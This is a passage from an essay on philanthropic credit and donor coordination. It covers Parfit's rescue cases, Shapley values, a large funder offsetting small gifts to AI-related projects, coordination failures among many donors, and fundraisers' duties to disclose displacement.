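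In the second example, only four people are available, and it takes all four to save the hundred miners. One of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His share at the mine would be only 25 lives, so the view implies that he should leave, even though the hundred miners would then die. Parfit concluded that people should do whatever leads to the most lives saved overall, no matter how many others help.

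Sempere replied that Shapley values give the right answer in both cases. He includes what the rescuer would have done if fewer people had turned up. With his inputs, the fifth rescuer's credit is 28 lives if she leaves to save the ten and 26 if she stays. In the second example, the rescuer's credit is 62.5 lives if he joins and 50 if he leaves.

The first difference, 2 lives, is the ten extra lives divided by five rescuers. The second, 12.5, is fifty extra lives divided by four. As long as the assumptions about smaller groups stay the same, a person's Shapley value goes up by the improvement in the total divided by the number of people involved. The choice with the most credit is then always the one with the best total, but she has to work out the totals first, and by then she has already applied Parfit's test.

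A donor who skips that step can choose the worse gift. Suppose that if she gives to the monitoring team, Coefficient would cut its own funding for the team by the same amount and spend the money on its marginal grants. By her earlier ratings, $10,000 is worth 30 units (in thousands) at the team, 10 in Coefficient's marginal grants and 15 at the long-timeline project that nobody else will fund. If she gives to the team, she and Coefficient together produce 40 units, and her half is 20. If she gives to the long-timeline project, she gets credit for its 15 units. The team looks better, but choosing it leaves the world with 40 units instead of 45, because Coefficient would have paid for the team anyway. To fix this, she has to count the fact that she would have funded the team if Coefficient hadn't. Her credit for choosing the long-timeline project is then ½ × 30 + ½ × (45 − 30), or 22.5, which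 is more than the 20 she gets for choosing the team.

How to share credit for past work and where to give the next dollar are separate questions. Credit matters when people decide whom to thank, reward or pay. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes a hypothetical case in which two organizations each spend $6 and together raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. Each can truthfully tell its donors that it turned $6 into $10, but the donors have spent $12 in all. 80,000 Hours recommends judging the two as a single organization and dividing the money according to how much each contributed. If one has already done its part, however, a donor should be willing to pay the other up to $10 to do its part.

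Parfit thought that the effects of sets of acts matter, as well as the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot made a difference, but both people acted wrongly because together they killed him. In the same way, an act that helps nobody by itself can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together help people. A donor might defend a displaced gift on these grounds, since she and Coefficient together paid for the team.

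Parfit set a limit to this, however. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for wounded men in a desert. The cart is full when one more person arrives with a pint, and Parfit thought she had no reason to add it, because it would only make the cart overflow. A fully displaced gift is like that last pint, except that Coefficient makes room for it by moving the same amount of its own money elsewhere, so the gift is worth whatever that money achieves there.

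### When every donor makes the same comparison

The counterfactual test can mislead donors who all use it at once. Suppose fifty small donors have $10,000 each, and all rate the monitoring team, which has a $500,000 gap, at 3 per dollar. Coefficient has $1 million for this sort of work and would fund the team first. It would also like to open a testing laboratory, which they all rate at 2 per dollar but which needs at least $1 million to open. Any money left over goes to bigger budgets for existing grantees, at 1 per dollar. Each donor has a second choice worth 1.2 per dollar.

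Every donor sees that Coefficient will pay for the team, so she gives to her second choice instead. Coefficient then pays for the team and is left $500,000 short of what the laboratory needs.

| | All fifty leave the team | All fifty fund the team |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring team | $500,000 from Coefficient | $500,000 from the donors |
| Testing laboratory | $0 | $1 million from Coefficient |
| Bigger budgets for grantees | $500,000 | $0 |
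| Donors' second choices | $500,000 | $0 |
| Total value (millions of units) | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Each of the fifty donors calculated correctly. With the other 49 gone, her $10,000 gift to the team would only have added $10,000 to the grantees' budgets, which is worth less than her second choice. Parfit thought that in a case like this, a person should also ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better, and whether she could persuade it to. Hilary Greaves, in *Doing good together*, argues that individuals can take this advice just by coordinating, without treating the group as an agent in its own right.

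Persuading 49 strangers is hard, but she may not have to. If her gift brought the donors' total to $500,000, the laboratory would open because of her, a gain of about 1 million units. Even a 1 in 500 chance of that would make giving to the team as good as her second choice. Parfit also considered it a mistake to ignore small chances of very large benefits.

This problem arises because the laboratory needs all its money at once. If Coefficient could spend each freed $10,000 equally well, a donor who counted the freed money would already be making the right choice. Many donors don't count it, and 80,000 Hours often sees people subtract what someone else would have done anyway without adding back what that person is now free to do.

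Donors can also do harm by waiting for one another, as in GiveWell's giver's dilemma. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* describes how fundraising then drags on and distracts a charity's leaders. Charities also learn to hide their reserves and inflate their requests, so one that needs $30 asks for $100. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, two donors have the same favorite charity, but each expects the other to fund it and gives to a second choice, so the favorite gets nothing.

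### Giving to the best project on a shared list

In a 2016 article for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argues that donors should stop trying to be the last resort. A donor who finds a project good enough for the whole community to fund should give until its funding gap is filled, she runs out of money, or she has covered a third of its budget. She only has to compare the project with one standard, and later donors don't have to investigate it. In the example of the fifty donors, donors following this rule would fund both the team and the laboratory.

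Todd also suggested that donors who agree on a project could each pay in proportion to their total giving. This works for donors of similar size, but if the donor gives $10,000 a year and Coefficient gives $1 billion, her share of a $500,000 funding gap is about $5.

In his essay *GiveWell*, Hoffman similarly advises a donor to consider what others have already given but ignore anyone who might step in if she doesn't give. His mother supported a San Francisco soup kitchen and a women's art collective in Haiti. When she mentioned the collective to the man who ran the soup kitchen, he asked how to contact it, because he sometimes had more money than he needed and passed the extra on to charities he trusted.

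She was happy with either use of her money, but a donor whose timelines differ from Coefficient's may not be. In the two-scenario model, the donor who sees an 80 percent chance of early arrival when Coefficient sees 40 percent values a short-timeline gift at 2 per dollar if it is not displaced and 1 if it is fully displaced. Under Todd's rule she would give to the monitoring team, because it is good enough by anyone's standards. But if Coefficient displaced the whole gift, she would achieve half as much as she would by giving to an equally good short-timeline project that Coefficient had missed.

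Todd's rule assumes that donors roughly agree on what is worth funding. 80,000 Hours accepts that a donor can more or less ignore the money her gift frees up if whoever gets it would do little good with it by her standards. Coefficient would do more than a little good with it, but it disagrees with her about timing enough to matter.

Choosing the missed project can be cooperative. In the model, Coefficient values its last dollar equally in both kinds of work, so it loses nothing by its own standards if her $10,000 goes to a short-timeline project as good as the ones it funds. If Coefficient knows the project and thinks it is poor, she has some reason to doubt her own view. 80,000 Hours recommends such humility about disagreements in general, and that advice applies to timelines too. If she moved halfway toward Coefficient's forecast, to 60 percent, the short-timeline gift would be worth 1.5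 per dollar to her instead of 2.

80,000 Hours also urges people to compromise when they would lose little by it. In its example, a person rates one option at 10 and another at 11, while everyone else rates the first at 30 and the second at 10. It advises the person to choose the first and expect similar favors in return.

Small donors who disagree about timelines could do this with each other. Suppose our donor knows someone who thinks the chance of early arrival is only 20 percent, and that Coefficient wouldn't displace either of their gifts. If each gives a dollar to the kind of work they prefer, the two dollars are worth 2.33 to her and 1.83 to him. If they instead both give their dollar to a project that helps on either timeline, which each values at 1.3 per dollar, the two dollars are worth 2.6 to each of them.

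### What to tell small donors

A donor can't make these choices well if the charity doesn't disclose displacement. Suppose Coefficient has told the monitoring team's director that it will subtract other gifts from its grant. She then writes to the donor that $10,000 would pay for a part-time tester. The money may well pay the tester's salary, but the team would have hired the tester without it.

80,000 Hours notes that by ordinary standards a fundraiser may leave out reasons not to give, but it argues that when the stakes are high, people should volunteer important facts that count against them. By that higher standard, the director should say that she expects Coefficient to reduce its grant. She can still honestly argue that the gift would arrive sooner than the grant, that it is certain while the grant isn't, and that the money Coefficient saves might pay for something better elsewhere.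 If she doesn't know what Coefficient will do, she can say so and list the team's pending applications. The same standard rules out advertising a "match" with money that the team would have received anyway.

Coefficient knows more than its grantees do about how it responds to outside gifts. It has no duty to stop offsetting them, because moving money to where it will do more good doesn't wrong anyone who knew it might do so. But if its grantees ask the public for money, it should let them explain how it treats outside gifts. It can do this without publishing the kind of running totals GiveWell avoided.

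The donor has some duties too. She could keep d at zero by hiding her gift until Coefficient has paid. If she does this by giving late, she deceives nobody, though the team has to wait for its money. If she instead asked the team to leave her off the list of funders it gives Coefficient, she would be asking it to mislead the funder that pays for most of its work, and $10,000 isn't worth that risk.
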